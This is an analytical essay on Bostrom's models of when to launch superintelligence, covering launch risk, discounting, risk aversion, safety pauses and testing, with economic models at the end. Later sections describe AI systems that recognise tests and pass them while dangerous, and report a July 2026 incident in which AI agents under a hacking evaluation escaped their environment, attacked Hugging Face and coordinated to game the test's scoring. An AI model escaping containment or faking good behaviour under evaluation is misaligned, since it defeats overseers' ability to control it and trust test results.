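People have more reason to wait when success would bring fewer years of life, because a year of ordinary life is then a larger share of what they could gain. At a launch risk of 10%, waiting another year loses them an average of 31.5 years if success brings 1,400, but only 1.35 if it brings 60. Waiting also gains them 15.8 years in the first case and 1.6 in the second, counting both the year itself and the added safety. Another year's wait is therefore worthwhile only if people expect the shorter life.

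With a starting risk of 20% and a prize of 60 years, launching today gives people an average of 48 more years of life, compared with 40 without superintelligence. Waiting almost 11 years raises the average to 52. Under the now-or-never model, people should launch today because the risk is below the break-even level of 33% for this prize, but doing so would lose them about four years each on average compared with waiting. Waiting makes little difference with a prize of 1,400 years, where the recommended delay of eight months raises the average from 1,120 years to about 1,121.

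At the other end of the table, a life longer than 1,400 years makes little difference. As m1 approaches zero, the threshold approaches m0/(m0 + r), which is 19.2% at 10% progress, and from a starting risk of 50% the best delay is still nine years. With a longer life to gain, people lose more by dying before launch, but they lose more by dying at launch in the same proportion. One commenter on Bostrom's post was therefore wrong to suggest that if he had picked a million or a billion years, the model would favour launching immediately in all but extreme cases. A sceptic who wants a much later date would do better to argue that success might add only a few decades.

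### One launch, one decision-maker and a known risk

Bostrom notes that this model simplifies by assuming that people could launch AGI today, that death rates stay constant until they do, that safety improves at a steady rate, and that nobody learns anything about a system's safety beyond what that rate implies.

People who can't learn more about today's launch risk, p0, before launching need only their average estimate of it to decide how long to wait, because E(t) is linear in p0. If they think 10% and 90% are equally likely, they should wait 9.4 years, just as they would if the risk were 50%. If they could find out which figure was right, they should launch at once if it was 10% and wait 15 years if it was 90%.

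Uncertainty about the rate of progress matters more. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how to pace AI development, nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Suppose the risk is 50% today and research is equally likely to cut it by 1% or 50% a year. People should launch at once if they know the rate is 1%, and wait 3.9 years if they know it is 50%. If they don't know which it is, a wait of 3.5 years gives the highest life expectancy, averaged over the two cases. Compared with launching at once, waiting that long lowers life expectancy by about 33 years if progress is slow and raises it by about 530 if progress is fast. In the model, slow progress is therefore a reason to launch at once only for people who are nearly sure that it is slow.

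Another difficulty is that Bostrom's formula assumes a single launch, with all the danger from AI coming at that moment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* divides the danger of irreversibly losing control over AI into two kinds. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard comes from keeping a model of a given capability in use, since longer use gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues.

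Bostrom's launch risk resembles a step hazard, a risk taken once. Adding a state hazard to his formula, as an extra yearly chance that everyone dies, makes the best launch date earlier if a successful launch ends the hazard and later if the hazard begins at launch. Suppose a person believes that AI systems already in use have a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and that a successful launch would end that danger. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, the level at which waiting should end rises from 18.6% to 24.4%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% falls from 9.4 years to 6.8. If the person instead believes that the same yearly danger comes from the superintelligence and lasts as long as it runs, average life after a successful launch falls to 93 years, the threshold drops to 11% and the wait grows to 14.4 years.

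The formula also assumes that someone can delay the launch until t*. With several developers, the one willing to launch earliest sets the date. If two companies both put today's risk at 50%, but one expects progress of 10% a year and the other 1%, the first would wait 9.4 years. The second would launch at any risk below 69%, so it launches today, and the first company's delay protects nobody. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or indifferent to human life, because both follow the same rule with different estimates of progress.

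*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) replaces the single decision-maker with two rival states competing to develop and deploy AGI. As in Bostrom's model, more research time makes a safe outcome more likely. But the starting assumption is much more pessimistic, since deploying AGI without any safety research almost guarantees misalignment. The chance of alignment approaches certainty only as research time grows without limit. The paper leaves the best time to deploy for future research, so it provides no alternative to t*.

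The constant death rate also tends to make the waits in the tables too short, because it roughly triples the number of deaths during a short delay and so overstates what people lose by waiting.

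## Time preference, better lives and reluctance to gamble with years of life

Few people value a year of life eight centuries away as much as next year, but the waiting model weights the two equally. In Appendices B to D of his paper, Bostrom revises the model by first discounting later years, then allowing life after launch to be better than life now, and finally assuming that people are reluctant to gamble with the years they have.

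### Counting later years for less

Economists discount future benefits for several reasons, but Bostrom includes only pure time preference, which means caring less about something just because it comes later. He leaves out the risk of dying before a benefit arrives because the model's death rate already accounts for it. At his standard discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 50 years away counts for about a fifth as much as a year now, and a year of life a century away counts for about a twentieth as much.

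Discounting future years reduces the value of a very long life far more than that of an ordinary one. With a death rate m and a discount rate ρ, the rest of a person's life is worth 1/(m + ρ) present years. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18.2 present years, one of 1,400 years is worth 32.6, and immortality is worth only 33.3. A successful launch then makes the rest of life 1.8 times as valuable, instead of 35 times without discounting, and the break-even risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97% to 44%. Bostrom doesn't give the 44% figure, but it follows from his formulas. Someone who discounts at 3% and expects life after launch to be longer but no better should prefer never launching to a launch with a 50% risk.

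The best launch date changes much less. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the launch threshold from 18.6% to 15.1%. Starting from 50%, the risk takes 9.4 years to fall to the higher threshold and only about two more to reach the lower one, so the wait grows to 11.3 years.

People who discount the future at a constant rate and plan to launch at a certain level of risk will still want to launch when the time comes. Bostrom points out in a footnote that people often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. His example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this only if it were about 50% a minute. People who treated the launch this way might postpone it each time the chosen date arrived. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement, but he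 is more concerned about it where a single dominant actor or an international body controls the timing.

### A better life after launch

If a year of life has quality q0 before launch and q1 afterwards, the launch threshold becomes

p* = [m0 + ρ − (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)] / (m0 + ρ + r).

With a 3% discount rate, doubling the quality of life after launch raises the threshold from 15.1% to 24.7% and shortens the wait from 11.3 years to 6.7. If life becomes ten times as good, the wait is 4.1 years. The next table applies the formula to other discount rates, with launch risk again starting at 50% and falling by 10% a year.

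| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | 1.5% discount rate | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 6.0 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Better without limit | 9.1 years | 5.7 years | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |

In the first column, the quality of life after launch hardly affects the launch date, because 1,400 years of life outweigh anything people could enjoy while they wait. Quality matters much more at a 3% discount rate, which cuts those 1,400 years to the equivalent of 32.6. Doubling that quality then brings the launch forward by nearly five years, whereas making life after launch endless brings it forward by only about three months. The date therefore depends heavily on how much better life would become, which is probably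 the hardest input to estimate.

The effect of quality also levels off, for the same reason that extending lives beyond 1,400 years barely changes the date. A better life after launch raises the gain from added safety and the loss from waiting in the same proportion. It affects the date only by making the year spent waiting less important by comparison, and once that year is negligible (q0/q1 close to zero in the formula), further improvements have almost no effect.

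The threshold can therefore never rise above (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r). At a 3% discount rate this limit is 34.3%, and a 50% risk takes 3.6 years to fall to it. Bostrom remarks that a life 1,000 or 10,000 times better than today's would make little difference compared with more modest improvements. By the same formula, even an infinitely good life would justify launching today at a 50% risk only if safety progress were slower than about 5.4% a year.

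### When impatience favours an earlier launch

A higher discount rate lengthens the wait in the top row of the table but shortens it in the rows below. Discounting reduces the value of a long life compared with the ordinary years before launch, which favours delay. It also makes people less willing to wait for anything better, which favours speed. If life after launch is only longer, the first effect is stronger, because the extra years come at the end of life, where discounting reduces their value most. If life gets much better straight away, the second effect is stronger, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon.

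Bostrom observes that the effect can change direction when the improvement in quality is large enough, but he doesn't say how large. The answer can be derived from his threshold. Differentiating p* with respect to ρ gives an expression with the same sign as

r − (q0/q1)(r + m0 − m1).

This is positive, so that discounting raises the threshold and brings the launch forward, if

q1/q0 > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r.

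If safety progress is 10% a year, the right-hand side is about 1.23. The discount rate doesn't appear in the condition, so if life after launch is exactly 1.23 times as good, the wait is 9.3 years whatever the discount rate. The right-hand side rises to 3.4 if safety progress is 1% a year and falls to 1.04 if it is 50%.

Better health alone can produce an improvement of 23% on the ordinary health scale, where full health has a weight of 1. If the new medicine would restore someone from a weight of 0.8 to full health, that person gains 25%. For them, impatience is a reason to launch slightly sooner. Someone who is healthy now would have that reason only if they expected life to improve in other ways.

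### Refusing the coin flip

In the models so far, people are indifferent to a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once, because it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom thinks people may refuse the flip even if winning also brings $10,000 or an extra year of life.

To represent this reluctance he uses a power function, which economists also apply to consumption:

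u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

where x is the number of years, after discounting and adjusting for quality, and γ measures risk aversion. At γ = 0, every year adds the same value. At γ = 0.26, his middle setting, an even chance of a doubled life is worth only 0.83 of the life one has. Someone with 40 years left would accept the flip only if winning brought at least 102 years. At γ = 0.8, winning would have to bring 1,280.

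In the now-or-never choice, without discounting and with life after launch no better than now, the break-even risk is

1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ).

The highest acceptable chance of death at launch falls from 97% to 95% at γ = 0.15, 93% at γ = 0.26 and 90% at γ = 0.35, the three settings Bostrom uses. At γ = 0.8 it is 51%. Moderate risk aversion therefore only slightly weakens the case for launching rather than never launching, but a person who would take the coin flip only if winning gave them more than a thousand years of life shouldn't accept much more than an even chance of death at launch.

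Risk aversion also delays the launch. With a starting risk of 50%, a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the best delay for a risk-neutral person is 6.7 years. Maximising Bostrom's expected-utility formula numerically gives 7.7, 8.4 and 9.0 years for his three levels of risk aversion, and 11.8 years for γ = 0.8. At the middle of his three levels, the launch happens when the risk has fallen to 21%, compared with 25% for a risk-neutral person.

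### Where the estimates come from

The middle setting matches an experiment in Bleichrodt and Pinto's *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility* (2005). In it, 51 economics students in Barcelona imagined having one of two equally likely diseases and choosing a treatment before doctors knew which it was. One treatment would give 55 more years of life for disease A but none for disease B. The other would give 45 years for disease A and some number of years for disease B. The students said what number would make the two treatments equally attractive, and the median answer was 2.3.

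The researchers then added each student's answer to the first treatment and asked again, six times in all. Each step made up for the same loss, 45 years instead of 55, so each was worth the same to the student. But the steps grew from 2.3 years for the first to 5.3 years for the last (from 17.3 to 22.6), which means that later years were worth less than earlier ones. When Bleichrodt and Pinto fitted a power function to each student's answers, the average power was 0.74, or γ = 0.26. About a quarter of the students valued every year roughly equally.

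Cancer patients had given similar answers in an earlier study that Bleichrodt and Pinto describe. The median patient was indifferent between a certain four years in good health and an even chance of ten years or death, although the gamble offered five years on average. Under the power function, that answer implies a γ of about 0.24. But it also fits someone who values every year equally and treats a 50% chance as if it were 40%. The Barcelona method avoids this ambiguity because it uses the same chances at every step.

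*A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, supports the high setting, γ = 0.35. This much larger study surveyed nearly 1,300 people in Spain. One group said how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in various states of illness. The researchers used these answers to predict how a second group would compare mixtures of good and bad health. The predictions were most accurate when the number of years was raised to the power 0.65, which is 1 − γ.

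But none of these questions involved a gamble, so Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues say the result can't reflect risk aversion. They attribute it to time preference and the diminishing value of extra years. Bleichrodt and Pinto also name time preference as a plausible explanation of their students' answers. If the studies measured time preference, a model that combines γ = 0.26 with a separate 3% discount rate counts some of the same impatience twice.

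### From 25 years to 1,400

The studies covered much shorter spans than the 1,400-year life expectancy to which Bostrom applies their results. The median student's answers went up to about 23 years, or 25 in a second experiment on years with back pain, and the Spanish questions concerned a period of about ten years.

The power function also implies that people would give up the same proportion of a long life as of a short one to be healthier. If so, someone who would give up one of ten remaining years to be free of pain would also give up 140 of 1,400. *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* (Attema and Brouwer, 2010) describes the evidence on whether people behave this way as mixed, even for ordinary lifespans.

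As a check, Bostrom tries an exponential function, u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx))/κ, which makes people more risk-averse as the stakes grow. It also caps the value of a life at 1/κ, however many years it lasts. He sets κ at about 0.004 so that both functions have the same risk aversion at the value of a successful launch. The two then give broadly similar dates. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good, the exponential function gives a wait of 7.4 years instead of 8.4. Without discounting, and if life becomes longer but no better, it lowers the break-even risk from 93% to 85%.

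Bostrom's check is milder than it looks, because its κ is less than a tenth of the value derived from Bleichrodt and Pinto's data. They fitted an exponential function directly to their students' answers and found no significant difference between its fit and that of the power function. Dividing their average coefficient by the median span of 22.6 years gives a κ of roughly 0.046, which is equivalent to discounting each year of life at 4.6%. With this κ and the model's death rates, the break-even risk is about 34%.

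So the students' answers about the next two decades are consistent with a break-even risk of either 93% or 34%, depending on which curve one extends to 1,400 years. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues found that the power function predicted their second group's answers much better than the exponential one. This favours the 93% figure, but their questions covered only about ten years. The choice of curve affects the date less. With discounting at 4.6% and no further risk aversion, the wait from a 50% risk is 12.2 years, about three years longer than in the original model.

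The break-even risk also depends on whether people count the years they have already lived. The formula counts only years from today, so it assigns a value of zero to a person whom the launch kills immediately. But Bostrom's example of diminishing value counts whole lives, comparing ten years added to a life of 30 years with ten added to a life of 1,390. If a 30-year-old applies the power function to their whole life, the break-even risk rises only from 93% to 95% at γ = 0.26, but from 51% to 84% at γ = 0.8.

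### Average years and actual lives

Bostrom's formula applies the utility function to the average number of years people get if the launch succeeds, and to the average if it fails. This ignores the spread of lifespans, since some people die before the launch and others live for thousands of years after it. In the now-or-never choice, using averages doesn't change which option is better, because with constant death rates and no discounting the spread lowers the value of both options in the same proportion.

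The formula treats death at launch as a gamble that a person can lose, but it counts death during the wait only as a lower average, as though everyone gave up a little of their life for certain. For the person who dies, the two are much the same, since either way the long life is gone. The formula therefore gives a risk-averse person too long a wait.

A γ of 0.26 lengthens the wait less when the utility function is applied to the lifespan each person actually gets than it does in Bostrom's formula. Without discounting, and if life after launch is longer but no better, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.7 by the formula, but only to 9.5 with actual lifespans. With a 3% discount rate and life after launch twice as good, it grows from 6.7 years to 8.4 by the formula and to 7.6 with actual lifespans.

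## How fast waiting lowers the risk, and why a late pause buys more

Impatience and risk aversion usually shift the best launch date by a few years. Today's launch risk and how fast it falls can shift it by decades, and people know much less about either.

### Estimates of the starting risk

AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016, published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, respondents' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from AI had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

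Only a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and those at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Estimates depend a great deal on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% on a similar question put to the audience before a Harvard event, though people who attend such an event may be more worried than most.

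Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that people define "doom" differently. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the same interviewers it was at least 10%. Palisade acknowledges that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that they aren't representative.

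Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Irving gave no time period, but others have. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, calls 10% within a decade a not unreasonable estimate, but adds that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to such estimates in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* because scientific claims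 have to be falsifiable.

Bostrom's models use the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and none of these figures measures exactly that. The AI Impacts question covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so it includes futures in which people lose control but stay alive. Ten-year forecasts also depend on whether anyone builds superintelligence in that time. Someone who sees a 50% chance of a launch within ten years, and a 20% risk if it happens, will report a 10% risk for the decade.

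People who answer such questions presumably also expect more safety research before any launch. McAleese (2022) makes this point in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI this century, which assumed that humanity would work hard to reduce the risk. McAleese thought the risk might be 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment research, and guessed that a launch in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk.

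The difference affects the best launch date. In Bostrom's basic model, if launch risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch once the risk is below 18.6%. Someone who used the survey's average of 18.3% as today's risk would launch at once, while someone who used McAleese's 50% would wait 9.4 years. The first person would be treating future safety work as already done.

### Whether time makes AI safer

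McAleese also guessed at how fast alignment research would reduce the risk. He thought progress would speed up as more researchers joined and as they learned more about what superintelligence would look like, but slow down as the easiest problems were solved. He expected the combined effect to be roughly linear, with each year of research removing about one percentage point of risk. At that rate, the risk would take about 50 years to fall from 50% to nearly zero.

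He called the figure very uncertain but thought that being right to within a factor of ten was good enough for comparing AI with natural and man-made dangers, which differ by much more than that. Choosing a launch date requires more precision. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and declines in a straight line, people should launch at once if it falls by less than about 1.2 percentage points a year. If it falls at more than twice that rate, about 2.4 points a year, they should wait until it has disappeared, which could take 20 years.

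The rate also depends on what researchers are trying to make safe. If they work on one fixed system, they can find and remove its flaws. But companies keep building stronger systems, which may have new flaws, and AI is helping them do it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers thought a model called Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, though it says this is likely an overstatement. In a comparison of AI research decisions in April 2026, the same model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Safety researchers can use such tools too, so faster AI research could raise or lower the risk.

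Suppose safety work would cut the risk from a fixed system by 10% a year, but each year's stronger systems raise it by 8%. The risk then falls by only 2.8% a year, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% shrinks from 9.4 years to 3.3. If stronger systems add as much risk as safety work removes, waiting doesn't lower the risk. Even then, launching at once may not be best, because developers could stop making their systems stronger while continuing safety work. A model with a single rate of progress leaves out that option.

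Researchers' estimates don't show that AI has become safer over time. The median answer to the AI Impacts question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% a year later. But respondents also moved their forecast of when machines will outperform people at every task from 2047 to 2042, which leaves less time for safety work. The higher figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean they thought a launch at any given date had become more dangerous.

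It is also not obvious what would count as a safer system. OpenAI describes its latest model, Astra, as safer than earlier ones, but an analyst quoted in Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article says it may also be less transparent. A model that misbehaves less but is harder to understand could be safer to use today and still leave researchers less sure about its successor.

### Bostrom's two phases

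In his more elaborate models, Bostrom lets the rate of safety progress change. Phase 1 lasts until developers could first deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launch. He tries lengths of 0, 5, 10 and 20 years for Phase 1. The AI Impacts survey's forecast of 2042 would make Phase 1 about 16 years long, but respondents who were asked instead about AI that could automate every occupation gave a forecast of 2098.

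During Phase 1, safety researchers can't study the system they will eventually need to make safe, so they have to work on weaker precursors and on methods they hope will carry over. Once they have the actual system, they can look for ways it fails, raise its capabilities slowly, build oversight into it and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall".

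He doesn't expect the burst to last, because researchers will solve the easiest problems first. He therefore divides Phase 2 into four subphases:

- 2a, a few weeks or months of very rapid progress
- 2b, about a year of fast progress
- 2c, several years in which progress returns to roughly its Phase 1 rate
- 2d, an indefinite period of slow, fundamental research

The windfall is an assumption, though McAleese offers some support for it. He expected alignment research to become more useful as superintelligence approached, because researchers would be more confident that they were experimenting on the right kind of system. The assumption also requires the system to stay much the same during the pause. If a company delays deployment but keeps training stronger models, its researchers are again studying a system that keeps changing.

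### How slowing progress ends the pause

This example of how the pause works uses invented rates of progress, a 3% discount rate, a life twice as good after launch and no risk aversion. The launch threshold for each subphase comes from the same formula as before, with that subphase's rate of progress.

| Subphase | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch threshold | Risk at the end, if it starts at 50% |
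|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 3.1% | 34.8% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 11.6% | 26.1% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 37.3% | 20.2% |
| 2d | No limit | 2% | 52.7% | – |

With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. Waiting is worthwhile throughout subphase 2b because the risk stays above that subphase's threshold of 11.6%. When 2b ends, the risk is 26.1%. Progress then slows to 5% a year, which raises the threshold to 37.3%. The risk is already below that, so launching immediately is best.

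The risk is the same at the end of 2b and the start of 2c, but further waiting achieves much less once 2c begins. At the end of 2b, people gain 5.9 present years of ordinary life for each year of waiting and lose 2.6. At the start of 2c, the loss is still 2.6, but the gain has dropped to 1.9.

If the starting risk is 20%, it falls to the threshold during 2b, after about 0.9 years. A starting risk of 80% falls only to 41.8% by the end of 2b, so people should continue into 2c and launch after about 3.5 years. At 95%, the pause lasts 6.3 years. These pauses are shorter than the 6.7 years that the same preferences imply when a 50% risk falls steadily by 10% a year. The launch risk is similar, about 26% instead of 25%, but people reach it more than five years earlier.

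Within this schedule, the best pause is 1.3 years for any starting risk from about 22% to 71%, so people who disagree strongly about the danger could still agree on when to launch. But they would need to agree on when progress will slow down. If 2b lasted three years instead of one, the best pause from a 50% risk would be 3.3 years. It may be hard to tell when the fast period has ended.

The advantage of a late pause comes entirely from the windfall. In this example, the first 1.3 years of Phase 2 cut launch risk by 48%. If risk fell by 5% a year, the same reduction would take more than 12 years. If having the actual system didn't speed up progress and risk kept falling by 5% a year, the best pause from a starting risk of 50% would last 5.7 years and end with a launch at 37% risk.

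### When it pays to hurry

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 by giving up the safety progress that would have taken place during it. In one of his examples, AGI would normally become available after five years, but the best plan is to hurry through Phase 1, then pause, and still launch 3.7 years before that.

The reason is easiest to see if progress in Phase 1 is 5% a year, the same as in subphase 2c. A year in either then reduces the risk by the same proportion and delays launch by a year. Anyone who would rather launch than enter 2c therefore has no reason to want a longer Phase 1. Slowing Phase 1 helps only people who would otherwise wait through all of 2c. With a starting risk of 95%, launch risk is still 38.4% after 6.3 years of Phase 2, just above the 37.3% threshold, so lengthening Phase 1 by about seven months would be worthwhile.

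Hurrying helps only if the pause actually happens. Suppose launching now carries a 50% risk, Phase 1 normally takes five years with risk falling by 5% a year, and Phase 2 follows the schedule above. The next table shows a living person's chance of surviving until a successful launch, with and without a pause of 1.3 years. In the bottom row, developers skip Phase 1 altogether, which is the most hurrying that Bostrom's model allows.

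| | No pause | Pause of 1.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 takes five years | 54.1% | 68.2% |
| Developers skip Phase 1 | 50.0% | 71.5% |

Skipping Phase 1 raises the chance by about three percentage points if there is a pause and lowers it by about four if there isn't. On this measure, skipping Phase 1 is worthwhile only if the probability of a pause is above roughly 55%. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after launch, that threshold falls to about 35%, because an earlier launch is then worth more in itself.

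So the second half of "swift to harbor, slow to berth" matters more than the first. The pause adds 14 or 21 points in the table, far more than speed can. Bostrom thinks the arrival of AGI may be hard to change much because it depends on technical difficulty and competition, while company leaders or governments may have more choice about the pause. People who rush to AGI but then don't pause could end up worse off than if they had done nothing, and competitors who are unwilling to wait could make that likely.

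### If the pause itself becomes safer or more dangerous

The death rate may change once AI is close to AGI. Bostrom thinks a large change is more likely to be an increase, since such AI could help people make biological weapons or could set off a major war. A medical breakthrough would lower it. The next table shows the best pauses under the same schedule if the death rate changes when Phase 2 begins.

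| Starting risk | Death rate stays at 1/40 a year | Falls to 1/1,400 | Doubles to 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 3.5 years | 9.8 years | 1.3 years |

When death rates fall to 1/1,400, people no longer need superintelligence to live for centuries, but they still want the better life it would bring. Bostrom describes the pauses in his own tables as longer, but not dramatically longer. In this example, the pause for a starting risk of 50% grows almost fivefold. If people also discount the future at only 1.5%, the pause for a starting risk of 80% grows to about 26 years, because they lose so little by waiting.

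The breakthrough doesn't need to have happened yet. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then expose them to about as much risk of death as 9.5 years does now, because they would spend five years at the present rate and 45 at a tenth of it. Most could therefore expect to live until a much safer launch.

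In his pause model, Bostrom assumes that an AGI can't cause a catastrophe while researchers are studying it. The last column of the table also covers the case where it can, because a 2.5% yearly chance that the AGI escapes and kills everyone during the pause would have the same effect on the dates as doubling the death rate. Containment can fail, as it did in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face without the knowledge of the researchers running the test.

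### Letting test results decide

In the models so far, the decision-maker knows the starting risk. In Bostrom's testing model, the risk at the start of Phase 2 is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Safety work lowers the actual risk on the same kind of schedule as before, and tests give the decision-maker some idea of which starting figure is correct.

The chance that a system fails a test equals its launch risk at that moment. A system with an 80% risk fails four times out of five, and one with a 5% risk fails one time in 20. After each result, the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule, which makes each possible risk level more or less probable according to how well it predicted the result. Since a system with risk p passes with probability 1 − p, the average risk after one pass is

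Σp(1 − p) / Σ(1 − p) = 0.685/3.5 ≈ 20%,

where the sums run over the seven levels. After one fail it is

Σp² / Σp = 2.815/3.5 ≈ 80%.

These figures are for a test at the very start of Phase 2. In Bostrom's model, the first test comes only after safety work has cut the risk by 20%, which takes about ten weeks at the rates used above. By then the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers it to 24%, and a fail raises it to 64%.

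Each later test requires another 20% cut, because Bostrom assumes that researchers learn to design better tests as they make the system safer. In the example, the tests come after about two months, seven months, 20 months and six years, so they become rarer as the case for further waiting weakens.

Even two tests can change the decision, though. A person who plans around the average risk and expects no further tests would launch after 1.1 years if the system passed both and after more than five years if it failed both. Without any tests, the same person would launch after 1.3 years. Bostrom's full calculation works backwards from a distant final date in steps of 0.05 years, and at each step compares launching with waiting for the next test result.

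Under a plan of this kind, the decision-maker launches early if the test results are good and waits if they are bad. Bostrom finds that testing always helps in his model, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by reducing the risk at launch, but the gains are small because the tests are infrequent and crude. A system with a 10% risk passes a test nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten, so a single result hardly distinguishes them. He also warns that tests are valuable only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

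### Systems that know they are being tested

The testing model assumes that more dangerous systems fail tests more often. But a system that could recognise a test might behave well until its launch, and the most dangerous systems might be the best at this.

Suppose a system with a starting risk of 80% or more always passes, while the others pass as often as Bostrom assumes. The average risk after one test at the start of Phase 2 is then 51% if the system passes, slightly higher than before the test, and 38.5% if it fails. The risk is higher after a pass because only the less dangerous systems ever fail.

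More tests would make this worse. Ignoring any safety progress between tests, ten passes in a row would lower the average risk to 3.8% if Bostrom's assumption is right, but raise it to 61% if the most dangerous systems always pass. In the second case, a decision-maker who trusted the tests would launch because of the excellent record.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows that AI systems can try to learn how people are testing them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to game it.

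The incident undermines the assumption that a test result depends only on how dangerous a system is, but it doesn't show that the agents were hiding a wish to harm people. OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, and they were trying to beat the scoring. Investigators could read the messages and reconstruct what had happened, but a more capable system might leave fewer traces, particularly if newer models are also less transparent.

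Deception would also threaten the safety windfall. Researchers in Phase 2 need to know which changes have made the system safer. If they keep adjusting it until it passes their tests, they may make it better at passing them but no less dangerous. Launch risk would then fall more slowly than they believed, and they might end the pause because they wrongly thought they had reached the threshold.

Even a modest suspicion of this kind limits how reassuring tests can be. Suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a 10% chance that the most dangerous systems can always pass. After six passes, the average risk is about 17%, again leaving aside safety progress. Further passes raise it, because they make deception a more likely explanation for the results. To lower the risk further, researchers would need evidence that a deceptive system couldn't fake, or a way to make the system safer that didn't depend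 on its behavior in tests.

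## Economic models that value only people now living

Bostrom's models measure everything in years of life. Economists who study the same choice also count money, because advanced AI could make people much richer and because money spent on safety research can't be spent on other things. They use the value of a statistical life to compare dollars with deaths.

### Putting a price on a risk of death

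The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay to reduce their risks enough to prevent, on average, one death among them. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that researchers find these amounts by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they accept for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

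Economists price a small change in the risk of death by multiplying it by the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. The method fails for large risks because hardly anyone could pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance of death, so economists need a utility function for those cases. The value of a statistical life also reflects only what living people would pay for their own safety, so future generations have no weight unless an economist adds them.

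A 40-year-old American has about 40 years left, so valuing their life at $10 million means valuing each remaining year at $250,000. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares this with average consumption of about $40,000 a year and concludes that a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford, and a journal published the final version of his paper in 2024. He imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People choose how many years, T, to run it. They then switch it off and keep their higher consumption. For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If c0 is consumption today, g the growth rate and δ the yearly extinction risk, the best T maximises

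e^(−δT) · u(c0 · e^(gT)),

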